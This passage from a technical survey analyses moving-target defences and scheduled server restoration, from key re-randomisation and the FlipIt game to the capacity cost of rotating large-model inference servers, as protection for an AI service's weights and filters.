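If the operator changes the key every $m$ probes, the attacker loses every fragment found so far and starts again. After $j$ intervals, they have succeeded with probability $1 - (1 - P(m))^j$, so they can expect to need about $1/P(m)$ intervals, or $m/P(m)$ probes. When $m$ is no larger than $s$, the correction terms disappear and the sum reduces to

$$P(m) = \binom{m}{b} \Big/ s^b.$$

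The binomial coefficient is the number of ways to choose which $b$ of the $m$ probes are the successful ones.

The table applies this to the four-byte key, at 20 milliseconds a probe:

| Key changes every | Chance of success per interval | Expected time for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 10 seconds |
| 100 probes (2 s) | 1 in 1,100 | 37 minutes |
| 50 probes (1 s) | 1 in 19,000 | 5 hours |
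| 25 probes (0.5 s) | 1 in 340,000 | 47 hours |
| 4 probes (0.08 s) | 1 in 4.3 billion | 11 years |

In the first section, halving the renewal interval doubled both the attacker's and the operator's costs. Here, halving it multiplies the attacker's time by at least eight, provided the interval is much shorter than the attack. The attacker needs four successes in one interval, so the time grows roughly with the cube of the renewal rate. With a longer interval, the gain is smaller. For example, changing the key every 514 probes, or about every ten seconds, raises the expected time only from 10 seconds to 18.

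Le Goues, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues, in *Moving Target Defenses in the Helix Self-Regenerative Architecture*, built a system fast enough to use this effect. Helix changes the instruction key every 100 milliseconds while the program runs. It slowed a set of benchmark programs by 14% on average, and nearly all of the slowdown came from the virtual machine that unscrambles the instructions rather than from changing the key. At the 20-millisecond probe time, which comes from a real attack of this kind, an attacker gets five probes per key and would need about 2.7 years.

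That assumes the attacker sends one probe at a time. Le Goues and colleagues warn that an attacker with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, could send many in parallel. If 20 machines each try a different value in every 20-millisecond round, the expected time falls from 2.7 years to about nine minutes. With 256 machines, every round is certain to find a byte, and finding the whole key takes 80 milliseconds, less than one renewal interval. Both figures assume that the server can handle all the requests at once and that its child processes share a key. So a timer offers much less protection than the table suggests, and an operator would do better to change the key after a set number of requests. Le Goues and colleagues were investigating a version that changes it after every read from the network. Evans and colleagues suggest changing it after every crash, and also on a timer in case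 an attacker finds a probe that doesn't cause a crash.

Helix also uses the failed probes to help locate the flaw and tries to repair it automatically. The researchers repaired real programs this way for less than $8 a bug in rented computing time. The repair matters more in the long run, since changing the key only delays an attack.

Another remedy is to combine defences so that the attacker can't test them separately. If a program randomises both its addresses and its instructions, an attacker who injects code has to get the code's address and the instruction key right together, and can't tell from a crash which was wrong. In an example from Evans and colleagues, the attacker has to guess 32 bits at once, 24 from the addresses and 8 from one byte of the instruction key. An attacker who uses return-oriented programming still needs only the addresses.

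### Coverage, unpredictability and timeliness

*On the Challenges of Effective Movement* (Hobson, Okhravi and colleagues, 2014) turns these weaknesses into three conditions that a moving defence must meet. It divides everything an attacker might use into a static part $S$ and a dynamic part $D$, whose state at time $t$ is $D_t$. The entropy $H(D)$ measures the attacker's uncertainty about $D$ in bits. The mutual information $I(X;Y)$ measures how much knowing $Y$ reveals about $X$, and is zero if it reveals nothing.

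**Coverage** requires that the static part neither gives away the dynamic part nor is enough for an attack by itself:

$$I(D;S) = 0 \;\wedge\; \neg\,\mathrm{expl}(S),$$

where $\mathrm{expl}(S)$ means that an attacker can succeed using $S$ alone. A defence without coverage is open to circumvention. Many Linux programs failed this condition because their developers had not compiled the main program in a form that could move. The libraries moved around it, but attackers could build a whole exploit from the part that stayed put. Hobson and colleagues treat coverage as all or nothing, since moving nine tenths of a program achieves nothing if the remaining tenth is enough. In an AI service, renewing only the inference engine leaves the filter's settings in $S$, so the defence has no coverage against someone who can edit those settings.

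**Unpredictability** requires that the attacker can't easily guess the current state:

$$H(D) \gg 0.$$

The heap, where programs keep much of their working data, had only 13 bits of randomness on 64-bit Linux at the time, or 8,192 possible positions. Total entropy can also overstate the protection, because an attacker may need to locate only one instruction. One form of diversification inserts a do-nothing instruction before each real one with probability one half, which gives a program of 1,000 instructions $2^{1000}$ possible versions, or 1,000 bits of entropy. But the position of the thousandth instruction depends only on how many insertions came before it, which is usually close to 500. That position has about six bits of entropy, and an attacker who always guesses 500 insertions will be right about one time in 40.

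*Rave* (Blackburn, Wang and Ravindran, 2022), a newer system, shuffles programs quickly, but the results are often predictable. It freezes a running program, shuffles where its functions store certain values, and resumes it, possibly on another machine. The shuffling adds about 200 milliseconds on average, and about 1.8 seconds for the large database program MySQL. Most of the programs tested had so few places to shuffle that an attacker could generally guess the result. Nginx did best, with a 19% chance of an attacker guessing one position and a 0.7% chance of guessing three. An attacker who can keep retrying would need about 140 attempts on average to get all three, even if the positions changed every time.

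**Timeliness** requires that nothing the attacker has seen up to time $t_0$ helps with an attack that finishes at $t_0 + T$, where $T$ is the time a fully informed attacker needs:

$$I(D_{t_0+T};\, D_\tau) = 0 \quad \text{for all } \tau \leq t_0.$$

Ordinary layout randomisation doesn't change addresses often enough to spoil an attack in preparation, because it picks them once, when the program starts, and a server may then run for months. Hobson and colleagues discuss a scheme in which an app store gives each user a different variant with every download or update. An attacker who targets one user then has until the next release to study that user's variant, and longer if the user puts off updating. The same applies to any operator who changes variants only when deploying new software. Hobson and colleagues call poor timeliness the greatest flaw they have seen in existing techniques. They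 make an exception for defences meant to remove intruders, where the operator only has to decide how long an intruder may stay.

### How long it takes to gather code

Some defences also shuffle the functions or instructions inside each block, so one leaked address no longer reveals the rest. The attacker then has to read the program's memory one page at a time, following its jumps and calls to other pages, until they have enough reusable fragments for an exploit.

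*Methodologies for Quantifying (Re-)randomization Security and Timing under JIT-ROP* (Ahmed, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) reports how long this process took on 17 applications, including web servers and browsers. It defines four sets of fragments that an attacker might want. Depending on the set, the fastest time was 1.5 to 3.5 seconds and the average was 3.5 to 5.3 seconds. Attackers who started from different leaked addresses found the same fragments, though some found them sooner. The paper proposes the fastest times as upper limits for the renewal interval.

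These time limits may be too long. About 85% of the time went on searching through code that the attack program had already read, so a better search or a faster computer would reduce that time. The attacker may also need less than a full set. Bigelow and colleagues argue that even one second is enough time for a remote attacker to leak what they need and send the exploit.

Shorter intervals turned out to be practical. Ahmed and colleagues tested Shuffler, a tool that keeps rearranging a program's functions from a separate thread. It slowed eight applications by an average of 3% when it moved the code every second, 5% at 100-millisecond intervals and 12% at 10-millisecond intervals. ASPIRE's slowdowns in the previous section were larger, but ASPIRE has to fetch each new version from a server, while Shuffler only moves code already in memory.

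### A test with a whole intrusion

Real intrusions usually take several steps, but most evaluations test only one. *MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack that moved from a public web server through an application server to a database. The defence changed the paths that data took through the network, not the code, so the results are only suggestive for code renewal. Depending on the method of attack, the attacker succeeded 4–20% of the time when the paths changed every 10 seconds, and 54–73% of the time when they changed every 30 seconds.

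The researchers calculated these rates from the chance that the attacker's picture of the network was still correct when they used it. If scanning and exploiting together take a time $a$ and the paths change every $I$ seconds, that chance is

$$R(I) = \max\left(0, \frac{I - a}{I}\right),$$

and an attack with two internal steps succeeds with probability $R^2$. For the first of their three scenarios, the figures fit an $a$ of about eight seconds, which gives $0.2^2 = 4\%$ at 10 seconds and $0.73^2 = 54\%$ at 30. With one change a day, the same formula gives more than 99.9%.

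The formula assumes that the attacker starts at a random moment. In the experiment, the attacker knew that the network kept changing but not when. An attacker who could detect each change and start immediately afterwards would have 10 seconds for an eight-second job and could succeed nearly every time. Network defences also interfere with what the attacker does after getting in. When the network changed every 10 seconds, copying data out of the database took 13 to 15 seconds instead of 2.5. However, the connections that ran over the changing paths may have no equivalent when only code changes.

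Farhad and colleagues also reviewed 15 earlier studies of such network defences. All 15 discussed the load on the computer that controls the paths, but none reported its processor or memory use. In Farhad's team's own test, processor use rose from 7.6% to 14.9% at the shortest interval.

### Why few systems adopted it

Hamlet and Lamb (2016), in *Dependency Graph Analysis and Moving Target Defense Selection*, looked back on more than a decade of research and found few widely adopted moving-target defences, the most notable being address-layout randomisation. They suspect that many of the others disrupt what users and administrators rely on as well as what attackers need. For instance, changing a machine's network address unexpectedly also disrupts legitimate users' connections.

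*LIPPEN* (2026), which proposes a different way to protect memory addresses, says address-layout randomisation stood out because it works without changes to existing programs. Stronger designs such as Morpheus need much more complicated hardware. Moving code while a program runs also places more demands on the software. TASR needs the source code, and if it misses one reference to moved code, the program will probably crash. It also can't handle interpreted languages, so it would be a poor fit for an inference engine like vLLM, which relies heavily on Python. Jelesnianski and colleagues (2022) add that systems such as Shuffler scale poorly because they depend on background threads or approximate timing thresholds.

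Even researchers have trouble obtaining tools for continuous re-randomisation. Ahmed and colleagues tried to test six and could use only Shuffler. Two others were unavailable, a policy restriction kept the team from using another, and the last two failed to compile or run properly.

Randomising once, at start-up, is much easier. OSv, a stripped-down operating system that runs a single application in the cloud, used to place programs at almost the same addresses every time. Wollman and Hastings (2026), in *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, randomised the positions of the application and its threads' working memory, and found that start-up time, running time and memory use stayed about the same.

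### What a daily or weekly schedule can disrupt

A nightly restart does very little to stop automated attacks on a running server. The incremental attack on a four-byte key takes ten seconds on average, so a daily restart has about a one in 8,400 chance of interrupting it. Gathering reusable code takes a few seconds, and using a leaked address takes a fraction of a second. If a restart interrupts an attack, the attacker can immediately run the same script again.

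The attacker can also do much of the preparation on another machine. Anyone can download vLLM, look for flaws in it and test an exploit for months. Restarting the same version changes only its memory addresses, so nearly all of that work stays useful.

A daily schedule helps more when the attacker has to go slowly. Suppose the operator's monitoring would detect a burst of crashes, so the attacker sends only one probe every five minutes. Without renewal, the incremental attack would take about 43 hours. With a new key every day, the attacker gets 288 probes per key and has a 6.5% chance of finishing each day, which raises the expected time to about 15 days. A weekly schedule would add little, because a week allows 2,016 probes and the attack needs at most 1,024. An operator who can detect individual crashes could change the key after each one, which would defeat this attack more reliably than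 either schedule.

Slow schedules can also disrupt human analysis if each release differs in ways that matter to the exploit. If an attacker needs three days to adapt an exploit to a particular diversified build, and the operator deploys a new build every day, the exploit will be out of date before it is ready. With weekly builds, the same attacker has up to four days left to use it. The daily schedule stops working if the attacker can automate the adaptation to take an hour, or if the exploit depends on a bug that can be exploited the same way in every build.

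## How scheduled restoration removes an intruder

Restarting a server once a day may matter more after an automated attack has succeeded than during the attack, which it rarely interrupts. Scheduled restoration returns a machine to a known good image at intervals, whether or not anyone has noticed an intrusion. An intruder whose only foothold was on that machine then has to break in again. Whether they try depends on how hard it is to break in and how much they can gain from the machine before the next restoration.

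### A game of hidden moves

*FLIPIT* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this contest as a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Each player has a button that takes control of the resource, and each press costs money. Neither player can see the other press, so the defender doesn't know whether the attacker currently controls the resource. A player finds out only by pressing their own button, which wastes money if they already had control.

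For the defender, a press might mean reinstalling the server. For the attacker, it might mean exploiting a flaw or using a stolen password. Let $k_0$ be the defender's cost per move and $k_1$ the attacker's, both measured in time. If $k_1$ is 10 days, a break-in costs the attacker as much as 10 days of control are worth to them. Over a long game, each player's benefit is

$$\beta_i = \gamma_i - k_i\,\alpha_i,$$

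where $\gamma_i$ is the fraction of the time that player $i$ is in control and $\alpha_i$ is how often they move.

Unlike the simple accounting in the first section, FlipIt also includes the value of control to the attacker, so there is a point at which the attacker does better by giving up.

### When an attacker gives up

Suppose the defender restores the server every $\delta$ days. An adaptive attacker learns when the defender last moved each time they make a move themselves, so they can soon work out this schedule. They then break in immediately after each restoration and keep control until the next one. Each break-in gains them $\delta$ days of control and costs them $k_1$, so they lose by attacking if $\delta < k_1$. A defender who restores the server at a rate above $1/k_1$ therefore drives out a rational adaptive attacker.

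A non-adaptive attacker gets no information about when restorations happen. Their break-in falls at a random point between two restorations, so on average it gives them control for at most half the interval $\delta$. They give up if $\delta/2 < k_1$, so the defender only has to restore at a rate above $1/(2k_1)$.

If $k_1$ is 10 days, the defender has to restore the server more often than once every 10 days to drive out the adaptive attacker, and more often than once every 20 days for the non-adaptive one. If each restoration counts as losing half a day of control, restoring slightly more often than every 10 days leaves the defender a benefit of about $1 - 0.5/10 = 0.95$.

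The operator of an AI service would have trouble working out $k_1$, because it depends on how much the attacker values controlling the server. A break-in that costs $500,000 is equivalent to 10 days of control for an attacker who values it at $50,000 a day, but 2.4 hours for one who values it at $5 million a day. Against the second attacker, the operator would have to restore the server about ten times a day.

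In *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy*, Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues use rough numbers to work through a company's real decision about how often to replace the 10,000 keys that protect its staff's documents. They assume that an attack costs $10,000 and that each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year. All 10,000 keys would earn the attacker $40,000 a year, so an attack costs as much as the attacker earns from three months of control. Replacing the keys at least every three months should therefore drive out an adaptive attacker, and every six months should be enough for a non-adaptive one. At $1 per replacement, the company spends $4 per key per year on the three-month schedule and $2 on the six-month schedule. The estimate of what a stolen key earns assumes the attacker is a criminal, and a foreign intelligence service might value the same documents very differently.

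The defender can also make restoration faster and attacks harder. Bowers and colleagues point out that restoring a virtual machine from a clean image takes a couple of minutes, while a physical machine has to be wiped and everything on it reinstalled. They also suggest spreading a secret over several servers so that an attacker has to break into all of them.

### Fixed and random schedules

If the defender can't restore the server often enough to drive out an adaptive attacker, a fixed schedule is a very poor choice. In the 10-day example, a defender who restores the server every 30 days loses control again almost immediately each time. The attacker gets 30 days of control for effort worth 10, and the restorations achieve practically nothing. Bowers and colleagues criticise the common rule that staff must change their passwords every 90 days for the same reason. A thief notices the change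 when the stolen password stops working, and the interval is easy to find out because it is usually company policy.

The obvious remedy is to restore at random times. Van Dijk and colleagues analyse exponential timing, in which the chance of a restoration in the next hour is always the same, however long ago the last one was. Knowing when the defender last moved then doesn't help the attacker predict the next move. They prove that an adaptive attacker who keeps playing can do no better than break in at regular intervals $\delta$, where

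$$e^{-\lambda\delta}(1+\lambda\delta) = 1 - \lambda k_1$$

and $\lambda$ is the average rate of restoration. For restorations every 30 days on average and a $k_1$ of 10 days, this gives a break-in about every 36 days. The attacker controls the server 58% of the time, instead of nearly all of it.

A defender using an exponential schedule with the best average rate gets a benefit of 0.13 when the two sides' moves cost the same, and 0.75 when the attacker's cost four times as much. The improvement comes mostly from the change in relative costs. When the attacker's moves cost four times as much, the best exponential schedule is fast enough to make the attacker give up, and a slightly faster fixed schedule would also earn the defender about 0.75. Randomness helps more when the costs are equal, because the moves needed to drive out the attacker on a fixed schedule would then cost the defender as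 much as control is worth.

In simulations by van Dijk and colleagues, the defender did better by waiting for a fixed time after each restoration before starting the random wait. This raised the defender's benefit to between 0.16 and 0.86 over the same range of costs, mainly because the defender could move less often.

If an attacker learns nothing about the timing, evenly spaced restorations with a random starting time remove the attacker sooner on average than randomly spaced ones at the same average rate. Random spacing produces some long gaps, and an attacker who breaks in at an arbitrary moment is more likely to land in a long gap than a short one.

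A more serious problem with applying these results to servers is that the model's attacker learns of a restoration only by breaking in again. In practice, a hidden program could send its owner regular messages, which would stop as soon as the operator wiped the server, and the owner could return at once. Random timing would then gain the defender almost nothing. An average interval shorter than $k_1$ should still make the attacker give up, since each break-in would on average cost more than it gained.

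### Systems that restore on a schedule

Self-cleansing intrusion tolerance (SCIT) is the most direct use of this idea. In *SCIT Based Moving Target Defense Reduces and Shifts Attack Surface*, Nagarajan and Sood describe several virtual copies of a server that take turns online. In their illustration, five copies serve users while the system wipes three others and reloads them from a clean image. Each copy goes offline after a set exposure time, whether or not there has been an attack. Dark Reading's *New Intrusion Tolerance Technology Treats Attacks as Inevitable* reported in 2008 that one demonstration replaced a DNS server, which looks up internet addresses, every 45 seconds. Sood said the method suited short transactions but not streaming or file transfers.

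Nagarajan and Sood tested how much extra work rotation caused an attacker trying to get into an Apache Tomcat web server. A rotation took 44 seconds. If it happened while the attacker was guessing passwords, they had to find the new server and start guessing again, which took another 166 seconds. The test used ready-made exploits, so it left out the time needed to develop one. But running a script for another 166 seconds takes an attacker very little effort. With the four-hour exposure time used in another of their tests, an attacker who lost 166 seconds after every rotation would still control the server almost 99% of the time. They might lose even less time, because a password they had already guessed would presumably still work on a fresh copy of the same image.

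The security consultant Thomas Ptacek raised much the same objection in 2008, telling Dark Reading that SCIT replaced one vulnerable server with another and that "attacks take milliseconds, not days". Nagarajan and Sood's later version alternates between two web servers, Apache and Nginx, so some exploits for one will fail on the other. An attacker with a single exploit could still wait for the vulnerable server to come back online.

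Castro and Liskov, in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, combine restoration with voting. Their system runs $3f+1$ replicas of a service, and a user accepts an answer once $f+1$ replicas agree on it. The service stays correct if an attacker controls no more than $f$ replicas, so four replicas can tolerate one under the attacker's control. The replicas take turns to recover, which keeps the service running. Because of this restoration, an attacker can't defeat a four-replica service by taking over one replica this year and another next year. They have to take over more than $f$ replicas within a window of vulnerability, which Castro and Liskov could keep to between 2 and 10 minutes with little effect on the service's speed.

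This design also guards against an attacker switching off the restorations. A hardware timer periodically interrupts the replica and starts a recovery program from read-only memory. The intruder can't change the timer or the program without physical access to the machine. The replica then gets new communication keys, so that someone who stole the old ones can't impersonate it. It also compares its data with the other replicas' and replaces whatever is wrong.

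If all the replicas run the same software, an attacker may be able to take over all of them with one exploit in a few seconds. Castro and Liskov therefore recommend running different operating systems and different implementations of the service. They also suggest generating a new, obfuscated version of the software at each recovery. They concede that these versions don't resist attack for long, but an attacker would have only minutes to break each one.

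An AI operator could most easily use voting for the parts of the service that always give the same answer to the same request, such as the key service's policy or the routing rules. A chat model usually generates text partly at random, so its replicas would give different answers unless the operator synchronised the random choices.

Phones now use a simpler kind of timer. *Reverse Engineering iOS 18 Inactivity Reboot* (Naehrdine, 2024) found that an iPhone restarts exactly 72 hours after its owner last unlocked it, and that a separate security processor keeps track of the time. Android Authority reported that Google was adding a similar feature for phones that stay locked for three days. TROOPERS's *iOS Inactivity Reboot*, a summary of a conference talk, explains that a phone's encryption protects most of the owner's data only until the first unlock after a restart. After that, some attacks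 can read the data even when the screen is locked. According to 404 Media's *Apple Quietly Introduced iPhone Reboot Code Which is Locking Out Cops*, the iPhone feature made it harder for police to break into phones held as evidence.

The restart works well on a phone because the data then stays unreadable until someone enters the passcode, so the attacker can't easily regain access. A model server normally fetches its key automatically when it starts, so the weights soon become readable again. The phone timer also does nothing about spyware on a phone in daily use, because the owner keeps resetting the timer.

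### How long intruders stay

Restoration is only useful if it happens before the intruder would have left or the operator would have found them anyway. Several security companies publish the median dwell time (how long intruders go undetected) for the cases they investigate. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) gives a median of three days. Most of the clients in these cases had fewer than 1,000 employees, and Sophos was already monitoring many of them. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median of 14 days, up from 11 a year earlier. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

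Thieves can finish much sooner. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) reports that the fastest attackers went from entry to data theft in 72 minutes. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) says this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes the year before.

| What happened or how often the system restores | Time |
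|---|---|
| SCIT replaces a DNS server | 45 seconds |
| Window of vulnerability with proactive recovery | 2–10 minutes |
| Fastest quarter of intruders steal data (KBI.Media) | 72 minutes |
| SCIT replaces a web server in a later test | 4 hours |
| Locked phone restarts | 72 hours |
| Intruders steal data, typical case (Sophos) | 79 hours |
| Median time undetected (Sophos) | 3 days |
| Median time undetected (Mandiant) | 14 days |
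| Median time undetected, espionage (Mandiant) | 122 days |
| Average time undetected, BRICKSTORM malware (Mandiant) | 393 days |

Even weekly restoration is frequent compared with how long spies stay undetected. Daily restoration would force a spy who wanted to stay for 122 days to break in again about 120 times, giving the operator another chance to notice each time. With an independent 1% chance of detecting each attempt, the operator would have about a 70% chance of detecting at least one. The attempts may not be independent, though, because monitoring that misses a method of entry once may miss it every time. The dwell times probably understate how long intruders stay, since they leave out those whom nobody has found.

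This calculation also assumes that the spy was on the machine that the operator restored. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes spies installing the BRICKSTORM backdoor, which routinely survives reboots and standard clean-ups, on network devices such as VPN appliances, which usually lack monitoring software. Mandiant also reports attacks on hypervisors, from which an intruder can copy a virtual machine's disk without logging in to the machine. Replacing that virtual machine every hour would leave the intruder in the hypervisor. The operator also has to protect the clean images. Mandiant recommends checking restored systems in an isolated environment because a contaminated backup can restore the intruder's access.

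In FlipIt, each move takes control of the whole resource. Van Dijk and colleagues say that if the resource is a company's entire network, the defender's move has to cover all of it, for example by patching every machine, changing every password and reinstalling all the critical servers. That takes much more work than reloading one virtual machine, so the easy restorations that make FlipIt's results look encouraging may not count as full moves.

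### When getting back in is cheap

In FlipIt, every break-in costs the attacker the same $k_1$, but in practice the first may cost much more than the rest. The thresholds then depend on the re-entry cost. Suppose the first break-in costs an attacker 10 days' worth of control because they have to find a new flaw, and each repeat costs only 2.4 hours' worth. Daily restoration would easily drive them out if every break-in cost 10 days' worth, but here it takes away only a tenth of what they gain each day. To make them leave, the operator has to restore the server more often than every 2.4 hours.

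Stolen passwords and login tokens can make re-entry even easier, because they usually keep working after the operator restores the server. Sophos traced 67% of its cases to compromised identities (including stolen passwords, guessed passwords and phishing) and 16% to software flaws. Palo Alto Networks found that identity weaknesses contributed materially to nearly 90% of the incidents it investigated. Mandiant, by contrast, found that software exploits were the most common way in, at 32%. The companies have different clients and define their categories differently, but in all three sets of cases, restoring a clean image alone would have left many intruders with a way back.

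In Bowers and colleagues' example of email passwords, a small increase in the price of a stolen password can make a failing defence succeed. They assume that an account is worth $2 a day and that a password reset costs $17. If a stolen password costs $4, the defender's best random schedule resets passwords only once every 289 days on average, and the attacker keeps most of the value of the account. At $18, the best average interval is 66 days. At $20, it drops to 10 days and the attacker gives up.

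Software flaws cause the same problem if the operator keeps restoring a vulnerable version. Kutscher estimates that attackers now start exploiting a flaw, on average, seven days before a patch exists. During that week, every clean image will contain the flaw. In the cases where Sophos could identify the flaw, the attack came a median of 322 days after the patch was released. The two figures are compatible because Kutscher's concerns the first use of a flaw, and the attacks Sophos studied could come long after that. In many of Sophos' cases, a scheduled restoration that also installed the latest patches would have fixed the flaw before the attack.

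An insider may not need to break in. In Mandiant's data, North Korean IT workers who get hired by foreign companies went undetected for a median of 122 days. Restoring the servers they use doesn't affect their accounts or their jobs.

The model also overstates the attacker's advantage by assuming that break-ins are instantaneous. *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time*, a paper from Tulane University, describes an online game based on FlipIt in which the attacker has to search for the defender's current state and start again whenever the defender moves. If the search takes a day on average, with the random timing used in the game, a defender who moves daily limits the attacker to having control about 37% of the time. Moving twice a day reduces this to 21%. The defender gets this extra benefit only if each move changes something the attacker has to search for, such as a key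 or a program's layout.

### Lasting tampering and one-time theft

In FlipIt, the attacker earns points for every day they stay in control. Van Dijk and colleagues intend it for attackers who want persistent control "as opposed to achieving a one-time mission". Someone who disables a safety filter to sell forbidden answers fits this description well, because their income stops when the operator restores the filter. If getting back in costs more than they would earn before the next restoration, they have no reason to continue.

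A thief who wants the weights gets nearly all their value once the copy is complete, and restoring the server doesn't take the copy back. The thief's profit therefore doesn't depend on the rate of restoration the way a tamperer's does. If one break-in is enough, the thief compares its cost with the value of the whole model, which may be worth far more than a few days of control over a server.

Restoration can still interrupt a theft in progress. A thief who starts at a random time and needs 72 minutes has only a 5% chance of being interrupted by a daily restoration, and no chance if they know the schedule and start just after one. In Sophos' typical case, attackers took the data about 79 hours after the attack began, so a daily restoration would have run three times before then. That would help if the thief had to start over after each one. But a thief who had already copied part of the file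 to their own computer could come back the next day for the rest. Detection often comes too late as well, since Sophos found that the typical theft took place 1.87 hours before anyone noticed the attack.

Some theft needs lasting access. A spy who wants to read users' conversations, or to get every new model as the company trains it, is set back by each restoration. Bowers and colleagues' example about keys works because the company keeps adding and changing documents, so an old key gives the thief nothing new. But some tampering only has to work once. A person who needs a single dangerous answer from a model could switch off the filter for five minutes and get the answer.

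## What it takes to rotate a large-model inference service

Restoring an ordinary virtual machine takes a couple of minutes. A server for a large model often takes longer, because it must copy tens or hundreds of gigabytes of weights into its accelerators' memory before it can answer a request. An operator with several servers can restore them in turn, which is called rotation. Frequent rotation requires either extra hardware or shortcuts that leave part of the old server in place.

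### One rotation, step by step

Kubernetes runs programs in containers and groups the containers into pods, which it starts and deletes as units. Rotating one pod takes seven steps:

1. **Drain the server.** The gateway stops sending it new requests and lets it finish the ones it has, which can take minutes if the answers are long. If a server restarts without this step, its users' requests fail or wait indefinitely, according to LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026), a post about the SGLang engine.
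2. **Destroy the pod.** Kubernetes deletes the program's memory and temporary files. This includes the server's notes on conversations in progress, so the next server has to process those conversations again from the beginning. If the service runs in virtual machines, the operator destroys the whole machine, including its operating system.
3. **Start a fresh image.** If the host has no copy of the image, it downloads one. At H Company, an AI developer, this took two and a half minutes.
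4. **Load the weights.** The engine reads them from a disk or the network, divides them among the accelerators and converts them to the format it uses. If attestation protects the decryption key, the server has to pass that check first.
5. **Warm up.** The engine compiles code for its accelerators. It also records long sequences of operations, called CUDA graphs on NVIDIA hardware, so that it can later launch each sequence with one command.
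6. **Run checks.** A script sends test requests to the model and its filters. Good answers show that the server works, but not that its image is genuine.
7. **Return to service.** The gateway starts sending it requests again.

An operator with a spare machine can start the new server before draining the old one, so users needn't notice the change.

### How long a large model takes to start

*InstantInfer* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) measured start-up times of about 50 seconds for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, 160 seconds for models with around 70 billion, and 300 seconds for models with more than 400 billion. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) found that the time vLLM takes to load weights grows in proportion to the model's size.

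A model can start much faster if the machine has kept its weights and compiled code from the last run. Finn's *Cloudburst* reports start times for a model with 122 billion parameters on one accelerator. With nothing kept, the model took 695 seconds to start, including 531 seconds to load the weights. With the compiled code still on disk and the weights in main memory, it took 88 seconds. The table compares the slowest and fastest starts from four projects, including NVIDIA's *ModelExpress* and *Foundry* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system built to shorten the warm-up.

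| Model | Full start | Fast start | What makes it faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 122 billion parameters (Finn) | 11 min 35 s | 9.6 s | Restores a saved copy of the running program, with weights ready in main memory |
| 1 trillion parameters (LMSYS) | 8 min 47 s | 32 s | Leaves the weights in accelerator memory |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro, 806 GiB (NVIDIA) | 8 min | 1 min 44 s | Copies weights and compiled code from a running server |
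| 235 billion parameters, without weight loading (Liu and colleagues) | 10 min 50 s | 3.9 s | Reloads saved graphs and compiled code |

Weight loading took 94% of the full start time in LMSYS's test, but that test recorded graphs for only three batch sizes (the number of requests the engine handles together). Liu and colleagues recorded graphs for 512 batch sizes, and their warm-up alone took longer than LMSYS's full start. A more compact number format cut that warm-up to less than two and a half minutes.

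The network can be slower than either. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, ran tests with 140 GB of files, the size of a 70-billion-parameter model's weights. A new pod was ready in 11.7 seconds if its host already had the files, and in 40.7 minutes if it had to download them from cloud storage. The download ran at under 60 MB a second, so a data centre with faster storage should be much quicker. Ten minutes is a reasonable round figure for a full start of a very large model from a local disk.

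### What a fast start leaves in place

Most of these methods save time by not renewing something. In LMSYS's fast restart, a separate program keeps the weights in accelerator memory, and each new engine connects to that memory. Before connecting, the engine checks that settings such as the model's name, number format and software version match. It doesn't check the weights, so if an intruder had altered them in memory, the new engine would presumably use the altered weights.

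NVIDIA's ModelExpress and LMSYS's *Let Tensors Fly* (2025) both describe copying weights from a server that is already running, and ModelExpress can also copy compiled code. If an intruder has tampered with the running server, the new one may receive tampered weights or code. ModelExpress verifies the compiled code on arrival, but a check that the copy matches the original would not reveal tampering in the original. Finn's 88-second start relies on compiled code in folders that outlast the server, so an intruder who can write to those folders could plant code for every later server to run.

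Finn's fastest method is safer in one respect, since the operator can save the program before it has handled any outside request. But the restored program has the same memory layout every time, whereas an ordinary restart would change it. An attacker who learned an address before one rotation could still use it after the next, until the operator made a new saved copy.

Restarting a container also does less than replacing its pod. Kliukovkin studied KServe, a system for serving models on Kubernetes, in which a helper program downloads the weights when a pod is created. If only the main container restarts, the helper doesn't run again and the engine reads the old files without checking them. KServe doesn't check files from ordinary cloud storage on the first download either. In Kliukovkin's measurements, adding a check took under 0.1% of the delivery time if the helper computed a fingerprint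 during the download, and up to 53% if it did so afterwards.

### What rotation costs in capacity

If each rotation takes a server out of service for a time $d$, and the renewal interval is $I$, the server loses a fraction

$$\frac{d}{I}$$

of its capacity. A ten-minute outage costs $10/1440$, or 0.7%, if it happens daily and $10/60$, or 17%, if it happens hourly.

| Outage per rotation | Daily | Every 2.4 hours | Hourly | Every 10 minutes |
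|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 0.7% | 6.9% | 17% | 100% |
| 90 seconds | 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.5% | 15% |
| 10 seconds | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% |

Defending against the more determined attacker in the FlipIt example requires about ten restorations a day. At that rate, full restarts would take about 7% of capacity out of service, a large but feasible loss.

If all the servers restarted together, users would lose the whole service for ten minutes each time. Staggering the restarts spreads out the same loss, so a large service always runs slightly below capacity but never goes offline. Red Hat describes this method for updating hosts. Its software stops assigning new work to one machine, drains it, reboots it and moves on to the next.

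Spare machines can make up the missing capacity. To keep $N$ servers working at all times, the operator needs $s$ spares, where $s$ equals the number of machines restarting at any moment:

$$s = (N+s)\,\frac{d}{I}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{Nd}{I-d}.$$

With 100 servers and a ten-minute outage, hourly rotation needs 20 spares and daily rotation needs one, rounding up. Small operators need more spares relative to their size, because an operator with a single server needs a second one however rarely it rotates. LMSYS proposes a standby engine that shares the weights already in the first engine's accelerators and can take over in under a second. This avoids buying a second set of accelerators but does not renew the weights.

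Operators may already have idle machines at quiet times. Kabakibo and colleagues found that peak demand in public records of requests to AI services was 2 to 20 times the average. Rotating servers when demand is low could cost almost nothing, though it makes the schedule easier to guess.

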